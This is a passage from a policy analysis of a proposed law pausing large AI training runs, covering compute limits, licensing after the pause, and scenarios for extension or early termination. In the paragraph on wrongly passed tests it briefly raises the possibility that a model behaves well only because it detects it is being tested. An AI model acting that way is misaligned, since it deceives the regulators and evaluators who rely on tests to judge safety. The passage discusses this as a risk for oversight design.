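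The compute limit has to fall if training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given capability drops threefold a year, the Commission would lower the limit to about 5.8 × 10^24 operations after six months and 3.7 × 10^23 after three years. If it drops sixfold a year, the limit would need to reach about 4.6 × 10^22 by then, which is below the floor. The legislature would then have to decide whether to extend the ban to much smaller projects, including some at universities, because that seems too large a change to leave to the Commission.

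Licensing would apply by default when the pause expires. This resembles what Ranchordas calls a "sunrise clause", which sets out legal constraints, such as safety measures, for a technology that has not yet arrived. Neither side would get everything it wanted by refusing to negotiate, because developers would still need permission and supporters of the pause would see large training runs resume. Both would therefore have reasons to prefer a better law.

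The last subsection deals with companies that might break the ban shortly before it ends, hoping to escape punishment. Drafters faced a similar problem with the US Bankruptcy Act of 1800, which Congress intended to last about five years. The Act let proceedings already under way continue after it expired.

### Three situations

Suppose first that developers never pass the tests. Legislators vote in December 2028 on whether to extend the pause, and vote again every six months as long as they keep extending it. If they refuse at any vote, the licensing system starts. If they approve all four extensions, licensing still starts at the end of 2030, even though nobody has shown that developers can control their models.

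The Commission would then have to decide how strict to make its safety rules. If they matched the tests that everyone had failed, no developer would get a licence and the ban would continue in practice. Looser rules would allow training that the Commission could not call safe. It might license modest increases in computation and refuse large ones. A legislature that found even this too dangerous could pass a new ban before the deadline, with three years of test results to justify it. People who find any such resumption unacceptable would want to delete subsection (5), but they would have to accept the risk that the pause never ended.

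If developers pass in July 2028, the pause ends in September, before the first twelve months are up and before the successor bill is due. Licensing applies in the interim. A fixed twelve-month minimum would keep the ban in force for more than three months after it had achieved its stated purpose.

The danger is that the Commission could wrongly declare the tests passed. An early end to the pause could be worth billions of dollars to the companies, so they would press the Commission hard, and a model might behave well only because it could tell it was being tested. The 60 days give outside researchers time to repeat the tests and opponents time to go to court. If serious faults emerged later, the Commission could tighten its safety rules and refuse further licences, but only the legislature could restore the general ban.

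Finally, suppose that legislators extend the pause to 30 June 2029, and an election that spring brings in a government that opposes it. The new majority can let the pause end in June by not extending it again. Licensing would then apply, and the government would have to pass a repeal to remove it. The government could try to weaken the Commission by cutting its budget, but licence applications would then pile up, and the companies waiting would have reason to complain.

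Fixed terms would give the commissioners some protection from a hostile government, though perhaps not much in the United States, where President Trump has dismissed members of several independent agencies since 2025. If the new government instead wanted the pause to last longer, it could use its majority to keep extending it until December 2030. After that, it would need both Houses to pass another law.
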